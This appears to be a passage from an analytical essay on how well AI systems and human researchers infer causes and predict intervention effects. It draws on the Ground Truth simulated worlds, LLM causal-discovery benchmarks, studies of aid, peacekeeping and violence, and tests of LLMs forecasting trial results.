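| Arrows drawn that were real | 0–43% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| Real arrows found | 0–27% | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Acceptable predictions | 4–75% | 21% | 16% | 43% |
| Acceptable prescriptions | 25–100% | 58% | 61% | 78% |

Most of the factors the researchers named were real, but more than four-fifths of their arrows were false, and they missed nearly nine-tenths of the real ones. They probably missed many of these arrows because they hadn't found the factors at both ends. If the arrows are spread evenly, a team that finds 36% of the factors has both ends of only about 13% of the arrows. This doesn't account for the false arrows, which were a much bigger problem here than for the LLMs that drew graphs from academic papers.

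The conflict world, which is the closest to the ministry's question about peacekeepers, has the least encouraging results. The Chicago team's first two graphs contained no correct arrows. The Johns Hopkins team found 27% of the real arrows in round 1 but only 13% in round 3. Both teams also made predictions and prescriptions for this world, but nobody could score them because of a problem with the simulation results.

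Elsewhere, the researchers often gave acceptable advice without understanding the world or being able to predict it. The most extreme case is the Johns Hopkins team's work on urban life in round 2. For every 100 arrows in the correct graph, the team drew about 41, of which 11 were real. It got 4% of the predictions and 100% of the prescriptions right.

### How advice can work without a good causal model

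The Chicago team also scored 100% for its prescriptions in that round and described how it did so. One task was to choose 200 residents who would have as many friends as possible if they were the only people in the city for 30 days. The team could try out four choices before submitting its answer.

| Choice of 200 residents | Average number of friends in the last week |
|---|---|
| Random (supplied by the builders) | 5.05 |
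| Typical mix of age, education and income | 6.15 |
| Matched to compare the effects of other features | 5.87 |
| Based on how near people were to one another | 6.36 |
| Clustered around the homes of people with many friends | 15.04 |
| Final answer, also using clusters | 14.10 |

The final answer gave these residents almost three times as many friends as a random choice did. (The paper gives the increase as 279%, but it is 179%.) Yet the team wrongly thought that friendships formed because residents looked for people like themselves, when residents chose places that suited them and met similar people there.

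The advice worked because the team could test it. The first two trials drew on social theory and achieved little, and the team changed its approach when the fourth did much better. A ministry deciding on peacekeepers can't run such trials, and it would have little need for a causal graph if it could.

The scoring is another part of the explanation. The explain test gave every arrow the same weight, whereas good advice may require only the one or two strongest. Prescriptions could also be easier than predictions because, for some questions, an action counted as a success if it moved the outcome in the right direction, while a numerical prediction had to be close to the true value.

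The two teams got identical prescription scores in five of the nine tests they both took. This suggests that the difficulty of the questions mattered more than differences in what the teams understood. Graziul and colleagues say that the teams did better than chance on most tasks, but the published tables include no baseline, such as the score for randomly chosen actions, so it is hard to tell how good the 78% average in round 3 is.

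### What explained the scores

Naugle and colleagues had expected the researchers to do worse in more complex worlds, and better with more data or a more accurate causal graph. They compared the scores with 22 measures of the worlds, the data and the graphs. This table shows how much of the variation in scores each group of measures accounted for.

| Measures | Predictions | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
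| Complexity of the world | 38% | 28% |
| Its size and randomness | 37% | 19% |
| Data collected | None | 14% |
| Accuracy of the team's causal graph | 1% | 9% |
| Best combination | 42% | 66% |

Complexity had the strongest association with the prediction scores, but scores were higher in more complex worlds, not lower as expected. Confounding probably explains this too, since the worlds were most complex in round 3, when the researchers also had the most data and experience.

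The 1% figure does not show that understanding causes is useless for prediction. The researchers told the organisers that their methods for predicting and prescribing had made little use of their causal graphs. The graphs were also poor, as no team found more than 27% of the real arrows in any test. The analysis therefore compares poor graphs with slightly less poor ones, and leaves open what a good one would have achieved.

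The best combination of measures is only weak evidence that causal understanding improves prescription. It explains 66% of the variation in prescription scores, and Naugle and colleagues attribute 52 percentage points of that to how well the teams had identified the factors in each world. But its four measures were chosen from 22 to explain only 18 scores, which were not independent because the two teams faced the same worlds and questions. If all 22 measures had been random numbers, the best one alone would typically have seemed to explain about a fifth of the variation. When Naugle and colleagues tested the measures one at a time, only one had a statistically significant association with prescription scores, which is about what chance would produce. They acknowledge that they had little statistical power. They also warn against comparing prediction or prescription scores between worlds,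 because the questions were so different.

The evidence on the effect of more data is somewhat better, because a third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applied its own methods to different amounts of data from the same worlds. It repeated the round 1 explain test with the data each of the other teams had collected, then with everything the simulations had produced. In the disaster world, the team found 26% of the real arrows with the full data, up from 14–16%. In the financial world, the share fell from 3–5% to 2%. Volkova, Arendt and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Explaining and predicting human behavior and social dynamics in simulated virtual worlds* that existing methods struggle when data are noisy and important variables are unobserved. More data of the same kind may therefore do little to improve a ministry's causal graph. It may still help with prediction, since the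 average score more than doubled in round 3, but the worlds and the questions had changed too.

### Misleading labels

The Chicago team's most useful lesson for AI advisers is that variable names can mislead. In the urban world, some residents had the label "has Child". Researchers inferred from it that the world contained families, but the label only meant that a resident had higher expenses. The builders renamed variables in round 2 to prevent such mistakes.

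Familiar words also misled the team. It never discovered that the urban world had a separate process for eating, because visits to restaurants seemed to explain the behavior well enough. That process turned out to be crucial to how disease spread in round 3. In the conflict world, the team misread much of the data because it assumed that people had stable goals and pursued them efficiently. Yet the world's logic seemed fairly intuitive once the builders revealed it.

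Graziul and colleagues think researchers needed to see the world as its inhabitants did, by interviewing them or living among them. The rules allowed researchers to request such studies, but the simulated people had little to reveal. For example, a resident of the urban world "knew" the time without a clock, so an observer had no clock to notice.

These mistakes make the programme an imperfect guide to real countries. The simulated worlds were deliberately strange, so knowledge of real societies could mislead researchers, whereas it would have helped them in an actual country. But real societies are far more complex, and the researchers had experiments and complete records that no ministry will ever have. In practice, an analyst could therefore do better or worse than the scores suggest.

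### Several methods at once

The Chicago team also recommends using several methods, because most single methods failed on most problems. It tried dozens, from simple regression to neural networks, and ran online competitions that attracted 686 people. In the friendship task, a sociologist's ideas helped little, and a colleague trained in mapping suggested the clusters. The team felt confident enough to keep them after a competition entry arrived at clusters independently.

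Newer methods were not always better. The team expected neural networks designed for social networks to predict the spread of disease well, but they never matched a standard epidemic model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. The team later learned that the simulation's builders had used a similar model.

Using several methods is sensible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The Johns Hopkins team, which concentrated on causal analysis, sociological modelling and its own simulations, did just as well as the Chicago team. Both averaged 27% for predictions, and for prescriptions Chicago averaged 65% and Johns Hopkins 66%. Johns Hopkins also combined methods, so the comparison doesn't show how a team using only one would have done.

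### LLMs in worlds with known causes

No published test seems to have put LLM-based systems through all three tasks in a society built by somebody else. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It simulated a delivery platform with a known causal graph and had LLMs play the people. A team of other LLMs, also called CAMO, then tried to recover the graph from background texts, the simulation's records and experiments inside the simulation.

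| Method | F1 for arrows |
|---|---|
| Classical algorithm (PC), using data alone | 0.26 |
| Best method based on LLM reasoning, without statistical tests | 0.74 |
| CAMO with the weakest of five LLMs | 0.74 |
| CAMO with the strongest | 0.96 |

Judging from the scores, the graph had 13 arrows, and the best version of CAMO found them all and added one false arrow. That is far better than any result in the Ground Truth programme, but the world was small and familiar. An LLM that ran no statistical tests could apparently guess much of the graph. When Yu and colleagues removed the parts of CAMO that supply background knowledge, its F1 for identifying the outcome's direct and indirect causes fell from 0.90 to 0.46.

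The researchers tested CAMO's advice in two other simulations, where nobody knows the correct causal graph. On average, three of its five top-ranked interventions were effective for each of three outcomes, more than for any rival method. But they scored the graph in one simulation and the advice in others, so we can't tell from the results whether a more accurate graph leads to better advice.

LLMs seem to do much worse when general knowledge is little help. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested them on artificially generated systems with a limited number of experiments. The PC algorithm, with a simple rule for choosing experiments, had an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.23 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for randomly drawn graphs. The LLMs drew too many arrows. Deb and colleagues present these results as a check on a new benchmark rather than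 a verdict on LLMs. Still, the same algorithm did far worse than LLMs on the delivery platform, which suggests that LLMs rely heavily on names. If so, a label like "has Child" would probably mislead them too.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between prediction and understanding as the Ground Truth programme. It asked LLMs to predict a property of an imaginary crystal whose causes followed hidden equations. With six variables and only past records, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also run experiments, the graph's F1 rose to 0.80, but its predictive accuracy fell to 80%. Choosing between the two setups by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse causal model.

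LLMs also made poor use of experiments. In Yang and colleagues' tests, they typically used only about half of the experiments they were allowed, and those that failed often ended with a theory that contradicted their own data. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Shen, 2026) traced 94% of the errors it could attribute in linear systems, and 85% in nonlinear ones, to the design of experiments rather than the conclusions drawn from them. A ministry should therefore be cautious about letting an LLM decide which pilot project to run, even if it trusts the LLM to analyse the results.

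A successor to the Ground Truth programme would need new, unpublished worlds, since descriptions of the old ones may be in LLMs' training data. Independent teams would build these worlds in versions with helpful, neutral or misleading labels. The organisers would score explanations, predictions and prescriptions in every world, alongside simple baselines, and would allow only experiments that a government could carry out.

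Most importantly, the organisers would give the AI system the correct causal graph in a randomly chosen half of the tests. This would show whether causal knowledge improves advice, which the original programme could not do. Suppose that 65% of prescriptions succeed without the graph and 75% with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 330 independent questions in each half, a heavy burden for human researchers but feasible for LLMs. The organisers would also have to compare the same systems' predictions with the results of trials on real people.

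## What field studies show about interventions in conflicts

Many of the causal links an LLM suggests come from published research on real conflicts, so they are only as reliable as that research. Few studies can support a causal claim about whether aid reduces violence. Zürcher (2020), in *The impact of development aid on organised violence*, screened 11,343 studies, read 201 in full and kept 32. Most of the studies rejected after a full reading described what happened but could not estimate what would have happened without the aid. An LLM has probably learned from many more studies of that kind than from the 32 that passed. Some of the 32 are also disputed, including the best-known study of food aid.

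### Food aid and the wheat harvest

In one version of the causal graph for the hungry district, food shipments attracted looters. This has happened in real wars. By some accounts, armed groups in Somalia took between 20% and 80% of food shipments in the early 1990s and traded the food for weapons in Ethiopia. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, asked whether such cases are typical.

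The plain correlation between food aid and conflict can't answer this. Countries at war may get more food because people are hungry, or less because deliveries are dangerous. Nunn and Qian therefore looked for changes in aid that had nothing to do with the wars, and found them in American wheat harvests. The US government bought surplus wheat from farmers at a set price and shipped much of it abroad the next year, so good weather in the US meant more food for countries that regularly received it. The effect of aid is then a ratio:

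effect of food aid = change in conflict after a larger harvest ÷ change in food aid after a larger harvest

Suppose that after a good harvest, regular recipients get 4,000 more tonnes of food aid than rare recipients, and their rate of civil conflict rises by 1 percentage point more. That means each 1,000 tonnes added 0.25 points. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if harvests affect conflict through food aid and in no other way.

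The figure of 0.25 percentage points per 1,000 tonnes comes from Nunn and Qian's study of 125 countries between 1971 and 2006. Extra aid made civil conflicts last longer but had no robust effect on whether new ones started. The estimate is surprisingly large. The average country received about 27,600 tonnes a year, and the average rate of conflict was 17.6%. If the effect is proportional to the amount of aid, American food aid accounted for about 7 of those 17.6 points.

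Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, argue that the method could have given this result even if food aid had no effect. Over the 36 years, US wheat production, food aid and conflict all rose and then fell. Any two things that rise and fall once will look closely related if their peaks coincide, so 36 years of data may amount to little more than a single coincidence. They ran a simplified version of the analysis with worldwide sales of audio cassettes in place of wheat harvests. Cassette sales also rose and fell, and using them produced a larger and statistically stronger estimate of food aid's effect on conflict than using wheat did.

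Comparing regular recipients of food aid with rare ones removes only the trends that both groups share. Conflict rose and fell mainly among the regular recipients, so the comparison leaves that trend in. Christian and Barrett tested the full method on 1,000 series that drifted up and down at random. About 76% of them produced a positive estimated effect of food aid, when only half should have. When they reran the simplified analysis on year-to-year changes, which removes slow trends, the estimated effect became negative and was not statistically significant.

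Wheat harvests are a better choice than cassettes because a known policy connected harvests to food aid. In the full analysis, harvests predicted food aid strongly enough to pass the usual test, which fewer than 4% of the random series did. The link between harvests and conflict is the weaker half of the calculation. An analysis of year-to-year changes could also miss an effect that builds up slowly, for example if rebels take several years to turn stolen food into an army. If Christian and Barrett are right, the average effect of food aid on conflict is unknown, so the aid could still be harmful.

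Zürcher's review included five studies of humanitarian and food aid, one of which was Nunn and Qian's paper. All five found that the aid increased violence, and Zürcher called this evidence unequivocal. An LLM that learned from the review would probably assign high confidence to a causal link from food aid to conflict.

### Aid that insurgents have reason to attack

Studies of village development programmes have stronger designs. In the Philippines, the $180 million KALAHI-CIDSS programme offered grants for small infrastructure projects to the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) used the army's incident reports to compare municipalities that were just poor enough to qualify with those that narrowly missed the cutoff.

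Before the programme, eligible and ineligible municipalities had almost the same number of casualties. During it, eligible municipalities had between 0.07 and 0.11 more casualties a month; the sample average was 0.08. Most of the increase came in the six months of preparation, before any money arrived, and from attacks that insurgents started. Ordinary theft doesn't explain that timing well. Crost and colleagues suggest that insurgents wanted to stop a programme that might have made the government more popular, though they may also have been trying to extort money from officials. Criminal gangs without political aims did not increase their attacks, which fits sabotage better than extortion.

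The design measures the effect of eligibility near the cutoff, where the two groups are similar. Casualties were lower in the poorest municipalities, further from the cutoff, so the programme may have had a different effect there. Another study of the same programme, based on newspaper reports, found that violence by one rebel group, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, fell by 35%, while violence by the communist New People's Army rose by 41%. Crost and colleagues found increases for both groups, although the Moro increase was not significant in every version of their analysis. They point out that the newspaper data contained far fewer incidents and included violence up to 100 km from a municipality, an area that typically contains more than 35 others.

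Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme was similar, and researchers tested it in a randomised trial. Each village received up to $60,000 for projects such as roads and irrigation, and had to elect a council of men and women to choose the projects. The trial covered 500 villages in ten districts, with 250 randomly assigned to join in 2007 and the rest to wait until after 2011.

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2012), in *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, reported that Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme, which funded village development projects, improved attitudes to the government and, after the first year, reduced security incidents. In areas that were already very violent, it had no effect on either. They concluded that aid could stop an insurgency from spreading but couldn't contain one that was well under way.

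Thirteen years later, the same researchers interpreted the trial differently. *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) found that the programme reduced violence in the interior but increased it in villages near the Pakistani border. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Development programs in war zones* (2025), the split was between eight interior districts and two near the border, and was not explained by initial violence, ethnicity or opium. The researchers now think it depends on where the insurgents come from. Local fighters rely on their neighbours for food, shelter and information, so they suffer when those neighbours come to like the government. Fighters based in Pakistan don't need that support, so they have less to lose by attacking the projects.

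A donor who had read the first paper would keep such programmes out of violent areas, but one who had read the second would run them there if the rebels were local.

Because the programme was randomised, there is good evidence that it changed the level of violence, but the presence of foreign fighters was not randomised. Only two of the ten districts were near the border, and some other difference between those two and the rest could be the real reason for the results there. The explanation based on foreign fighters is plausible and fits the sabotage in the Philippines, but it is much less certain than the effects themselves.

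### Peacekeepers and hard cases

In Page Fortna's raw figures, fighting resumed about as often with peacekeepers as without, partly because peacekeeping missions tend to go to harder cases. After adjusting for how each war had ended and other signs of difficulty, Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeeping reduced the risk of another war by more than half.

Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) matched countries that had UN missions with similar countries that did not. Missions that arrived after a war made peace last longer, but those that arrived during a war had no detectable effect on when it ended. Missions during a war may still make it less deadly. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2014) estimated that in African civil wars, deploying 10,000 UN troops reduced battle deaths by over 70% compared with deploying none.

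Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek (2020) used a natural experiment similar to the one with wheat. African countries take turns on the UN Security Council, and when they have more power there, more peacekeepers go to the places they prefer. Carnegie and Mikulaschek found that the extra peacekeepers protected civilians. In a 2021 review, Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna called the relationship between peacekeeping and peace "extraordinary" because researchers using different data and methods had so consistently found a benefit.

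The remaining doubt is about factors that nobody measured. UN missions usually need the host government's consent, and a government that accepts one may already want peace. Suppose that peacekeepers have no effect, and that war returns in 20% of countries whose leaders want peace and 60% of the others. If 80% of countries with missions have leaders who want peace, compared with 30% of those without, war will return in 28% of countries with missions and 48% of those without. The missions would then seem to cut the risk by about 40% despite having no effect. This hidden factor is very strong, but it would have to be even stronger to explain Fortna's result, which had already been adjusted for the visible signs of difficulty.

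Peacekeeping therefore has better support than most of the causal links an AI adviser might propose. When a country's civil war has just ended, the research supports telling a ministry there, fairly confidently, that peacekeeping probably helps. It gives much less support for a precise estimate of the effect in one country, or for the claim that a mission will help when the government doesn't want it. In 2023, Mali's government told the UN to withdraw its peacekeepers, and results from countries that welcomed missions are a poor guide to a case like that.

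### Therapy and cash in Liberia

Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan ran a trial with individuals rather than villages or countries. They recruited 999 men, many of whom lived by crime, in Monrovia, Liberia's capital. A lottery determined whether each man received eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, $200 in cash, both, or neither. The therapy taught self-control and helped the men see themselves as ordinary members of society.

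*Reducing Crime and Violence* (2017) reported that therapy alone and cash alone both reduced crime and violence at first, but that these effects faded within a year. When cash followed therapy, the reductions were large and lasted at least a year. A 2023 follow-up, coauthored with Sebastian Chaskel, found that ten years after the trial, therapy with cash had reduced drug dealing and participation in thefts and robberies by about half. The effects were greatest among the men at highest risk. Therapy alone also seemed to have helped after ten years, but its effects were smaller and less robust.

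These results rely on the men's own reports of their crimes, and men who had received therapy might have been more inclined to give the answers researchers hoped for. To check the early answers, local researchers spent several days with a random sample of the men and gained their trust. They found little under-reporting of most sensitive behaviours, and men who had received therapy or cash did not under-report more than the others.

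The trial is strong evidence about street crime in one city at peace. It did not test whether therapy and cash would stop men from joining a rebel army, so an AI system that cited it as evidence about preventing civil war would be going beyond the trial's findings.

An earlier Liberian trial came closer to that question, and its entry in Zürcher's review shows the risk of relying on summaries. Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) offered former fighters farm training, supplies and counselling. The men who accepted spent less time on illegal work and were less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. Zürcher's table lists the trial as having no effect, but a note explains that this refers to attitudes towards violence. An LLM summary of the table that left out the note would present the programme as a failure.

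### The same data, different answers

Published results also depend on choices that readers rarely see, such as which years to include and what to adjust for. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of researchers the same survey data to test the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Across the 1,253 statistical models the teams ran, the estimated effect was significantly negative in about 25%, significantly positive in 17%, and not significant in 58%.

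Breznau and colleagues then recorded each team's decisions and tried to use them to explain why the results differed. Those decisions, together with the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results.

This disagreement is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all the estimates were small, as Maya Mathur and colleagues pointed out in a 2023 reply. The teams mostly disagreed about whether a tiny effect was positive or negative. More worryingly, a later re-analysis by George Borjas and Breznau (2024) found that teams with favourable views of immigration tended to report more positive effects, while teams with unfavourable views reported more negative ones.

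Research on conflict has similar disagreements, some about large effects. Zürcher describes three studies of India's rural job guarantee, which offers each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. One used English-language news reports and found that Maoist violence increased in the short run. Another used local-language newspapers and found that violence fell by about half in the long run. According to the second study, English-language papers over-report violence in cities, which is a good reason to prefer its results. But a reader of only the first study would have had no reason to suspect that the choice of newspaper mattered.

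An AI adviser could help here because it can rerun an analysis in hundreds of ways with little effort. If a recommendation depends on one published number, the ministry should ask for the range of results from other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. That range would still not reveal an error that all the versions share, such as one caused by an unmeasured factor.

### Carrying an effect to another country

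Even a correct estimate applies only to the place and time of the study. Zürcher's review covers several programmes that seemed to work in one setting but not in another.

| Programme | Where violence fell | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects run by US army commanders | Iraq | Afghanistan, in two of three repeat studies |
| Cash for poor families who meet conditions such as school attendance | Philippines | Colombia, where killings by the rebel group FARC rose |
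| Projects run by US army commanders in Afghanistan | Districts under government control | Contested districts, where violence rose |

Counting studies doesn't settle how aid affects violence. Zürcher's review of 34 cases reports that aid increased violence in 14, reduced it in 7, had no effect in 8, and had effects that depended on the circumstances in 5. Zürcher concludes that aid in conflict zones is more likely to increase violence than to reduce it. But if increases and reductions were equally likely and the cases independent, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would still occur about 19% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since well over half come from Afghanistan or Iraq. An AI adviser shouldn't treat 14 out of 34 as a 41% chance that aid will increase violence in, say, Mozambique.

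A better approach is to work out what makes the effect vary and then, as with the hard and easy cases in the invented peacekeeping example, allow for how common each type of place is in the new country:

effect in the new country = sum of (share of places of each type × effect in that type)

Suppose a village programme prevents 4 attacks a year per 100 villages where the insurgents are local, but causes 6 per 100 where they come from abroad. Overall, it would prevent 2 attacks a year per 100 villages in a country where 80% of villages face local insurgents, and cause 1 in a country where only half do. A ministry should therefore want the programme in the first country but not in the second, even though its effect within each type of village is the same in both.

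The calculation goes wrong if the analyst divides places by the wrong factor. In 2012, an analyst would have sorted the Afghan villages by how violent they were, and in 2025 by where the insurgents came from. The calculation also can't be used for a type of place the study never included. According to the project's page, *Randomised Impact of Evaluation of National Solidarity Programme*, the Afghan trial covered the north, east, centre and west of the country. It included no districts in the south, where some of the heaviest fighting took place.

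Findings about how an intervention can go wrong apply to new countries more easily than estimates of the size of its effect. Insurgents have attacked aid projects in both Afghanistan and the Philippines, and looters have stolen food in many wars, so planners elsewhere should ask whether local armed groups have the means and motive to do the same. Zürcher lists conditions under which aid seems more likely to calm a conflict. These include small projects, a respected authority that distributes the aid fairly, and insurgents who are local, have real grievances and lack the capacity for sabotage. He drew it up by comparing studies after the fact, so the list is useful for deciding what an AI adviser should ask about a new country, but it hasn't been tested as a way to predict whether aid will calm a conflict there.

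A ministry can measure the effect of some programmes in the new country itself. Few governments can afford to start in every village at once, and if the first villages are chosen at random, as they were in Afghanistan, the later ones serve as a comparison group. The ministry would have to wait a year or more for the results, and this method would not work for a peacekeeping mission that protects a whole country.

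## AI predictions of intervention effects compared with later trials

A ministry that can't wait a year for a trial could ask an AI system to predict the result. The prediction would be a forecast of a treatment effect, which the ministry needs, whereas ForecastBench and the VIEWS contests test forecasts of what will happen. Researchers can also score the prediction fairly against a later trial, because randomisation protects the trial's result from confounding.

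### Predicting a trial from its plan

An LLM may give the correct result of a trial because that result was in its training data. The cleanest test therefore uses only trials whose results came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Many economists register a public plan before a trial, stating whom they will treat, how, and what they will measure. A tester gives the LLM this plan, records its prediction and compares it with the result.

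Earlier tests often lacked this protection. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes one in which GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes for 319 published field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. GPT-4 may have done better because it remembered some of the published results. It also did worse on studies outside the West, where a ministry worried about civil wars would mostly need its predictions.

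In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) applied the cutoff rule strictly. A search of trial registries and working papers found 100 candidates, and 39 of them had a detailed enough plan and results that first appeared in 2026. Claude Opus 5 drafted questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. One question was by how many percentage points a shop's pricing rules would change the chance of a visitor buying something. Most of the questions were unusable, usually because the paper gave no matching result.

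| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drawn from the plans | 14,103 |
| Matched to a result in the paper | 5,307 |
| Result convertible to a common scale | 3,171 |
| Result is a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| Close enough match, after a few other exclusions | 1,459 |

The final 1,459 questions came from 36 papers. Astra's knowledge cutoff is April 2026, so its score covers only the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May. Astra had no web access.

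The trials measured very different things, so Vivalt expressed every effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is

standard deviation = √(share × (1 − share))

where the share is the proportion of people for whom the answer is yes. If half of them get vaccinated, for example, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. Astra's median error of 0.053 SD would then be about 2.7 points. On a test scored like an IQ test, with a standard deviation of 15, it would be 0.8 points.

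| Forecaster | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | Mean squared error | Same, minus trial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | not given | not given | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always predicts zero | not given | not given | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Two papers supplied 594 of the 862 questions, so Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper and then gave every paper equal weight. The last column covers the 538 questions for which the trial's precision is known. It subtracts the error that even a perfect forecaster would make because the trial measured the effect imprecisely.

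Astra clearly did better than both simple rules, with a squared error 47% lower than always predicting zero and 39% lower than using the average effect in the other papers. Its forecasts were only slightly exaggerated. When a forecast was 1 SD higher, the actual effect was about 0.86 SD higher on average.

But the errors are small partly because the effects are small. The square roots of the figures in the last column give a typical effect of about 0.20 SD and a typical error for Astra of about 0.12 SD. For an outcome that half of people have, those are an effect of about 10 percentage points and an error of about 6. Predictions with errors of this size are useful for choosing which of several programmes to look at more closely, but less useful for deciding whether to fund a programme that is worth its cost only if the effect exceeds 8 points.

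A few outlier papers also accounted for much of the total error. No single paper determines the result, since leaving out any one gives a mean squared error between 0.018 and 0.022. But a ministry can't tell in advance whether its own question will be an outlier.

The models' stated uncertainty helps somewhat in identifying which predictions may be far off. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The five newer models' ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is compatible with 80%. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, were too narrow and contained it only 65.3% of the time. Predictions with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a ministry that received a wide range would have good reason to run a trial.

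Vivalt also considered a stronger competitor than the simple rules, averaging the results of earlier trials of the same programme. This method had a median error of 0.093 SD in an older collection of development studies, but the effects in those studies were larger. After Vivalt rescaled them to match the newer papers, the method's mean squared error was 0.035, compared with Astra's 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Astra is therefore likely, but not certain, to predict more accurately than a good review of the literature.

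### Could the models have known the answers?

A model may have seen a result from a paper published after its knowledge cutoff, because researchers often reveal findings before the paper comes out. Vivalt searched for early disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides, CVs and news reports, and excluded a paper if any of its results had appeared early. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any results. They reported recalling none from the 39 papers but some from papers already excluded, which suggests that asking models can detect prior exposure.

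Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that a model predicted best, and every model still beat the average effect in the papers that remained. That advantage should have disappeared if leakage explained the scores.

GPT-5.1's performance on the newest papers may be the best evidence against leakage. Its knowledge ends in September 2024, at least 19 months before those papers came out, so it can hardly have remembered their results, yet it still beat both simple rules.

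Some of the plans contained hints about the results. For example, the plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions reported that a pilot had found differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. When Vivalt excluded the papers whose plans included pilot findings, Astra's mean squared error rose to 0.023. But the error from always predicting zero also rose, to 0.044, so Astra's advantage was as large as before.

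Selection is harder to rule out. Only about a tenth of the original questions reached the final sample, and the results that researchers never reported may have been harder to predict. Vivalt also found that studies with longer plans tended to have more accurate forecasts. A ministry that asks "would peacekeepers help?" gives the model much less information than a trial plan does. It would probably get a better forecast if its question stated who would receive what, what the alternative is, and how and when to measure the outcome.

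### Simulated survey respondents

LLMs can also predict an experiment's results by simulating its participants. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer each survey as a range of Americans, some shown the experimental message and some not. The predicted effect was the difference between the two groups' answers.

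GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public at its training cutoff, so memorization doesn't explain it.

The predicted effects were too large, however. They were about twice the real ones, according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Correlation doesn't detect this kind of error. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and an LLM predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. Yet each forecast misses by the size of the effect, so the mean squared error is the same as for always predicting zero. A ministry could use these predictions to choose the most effective message, but not to judge whether any of them was worth the cost.

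A ministry could easily correct an error this regular by halving every forecast. To do that safely, it would need results from similar trials showing that forecasts for its own kind of intervention are exaggerated by the same factor.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions on the same outcome. Some megastudies are field experiments that measure what people do, such as getting vaccinated, while others are surveys. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had for the ordinary survey experiments, but about as strongly as the pooled predictions of experts, so these effects were probably harder for anyone to predict.

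### Human forecasts of trial results

Human experts, the ministry's usual alternative to an AI system, also exaggerate effects. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post studies and invite people to forecast the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results, in *Forecasting Social Science*. The average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters.

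People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so a ministry that listens to its most confident expert is likely to do worse than one that picks an expert at random. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging several people's forecasts, reducing them towards realistic values and giving more weight to people with good records.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists' predictions were never consistently better than those of simple rules and were often worse, partly because the scientists overestimated how well interventions work.

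LLMs matched human forecasters on some studies several years ago. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM and human forecasts of a large experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining human and LLM forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

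No human forecasters answered the same questions in Vivalt's test, so it doesn't show how much better Astra would do than a panel of experts. But Astra exaggerated effects only slightly and its ranges were fairly reliable, which compares well with the record of human forecasters.

### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of two trials, is much less encouraging. In it, LLMs simulated the participants in trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and rural Ghana. Official records showed who had got a vaccine. One group in Sweden received 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. In Ghana, residents watched short videos, which in some villages offered cash worth about $3 or $10.

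The LLM received each participant's profile, the setting and the treatment, and gave a probability that the participant would get vaccinated. The team then calculated the effect as it would for real people. It compared the results with those for the 60% of participants it had set aside for testing. In that group, the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points.

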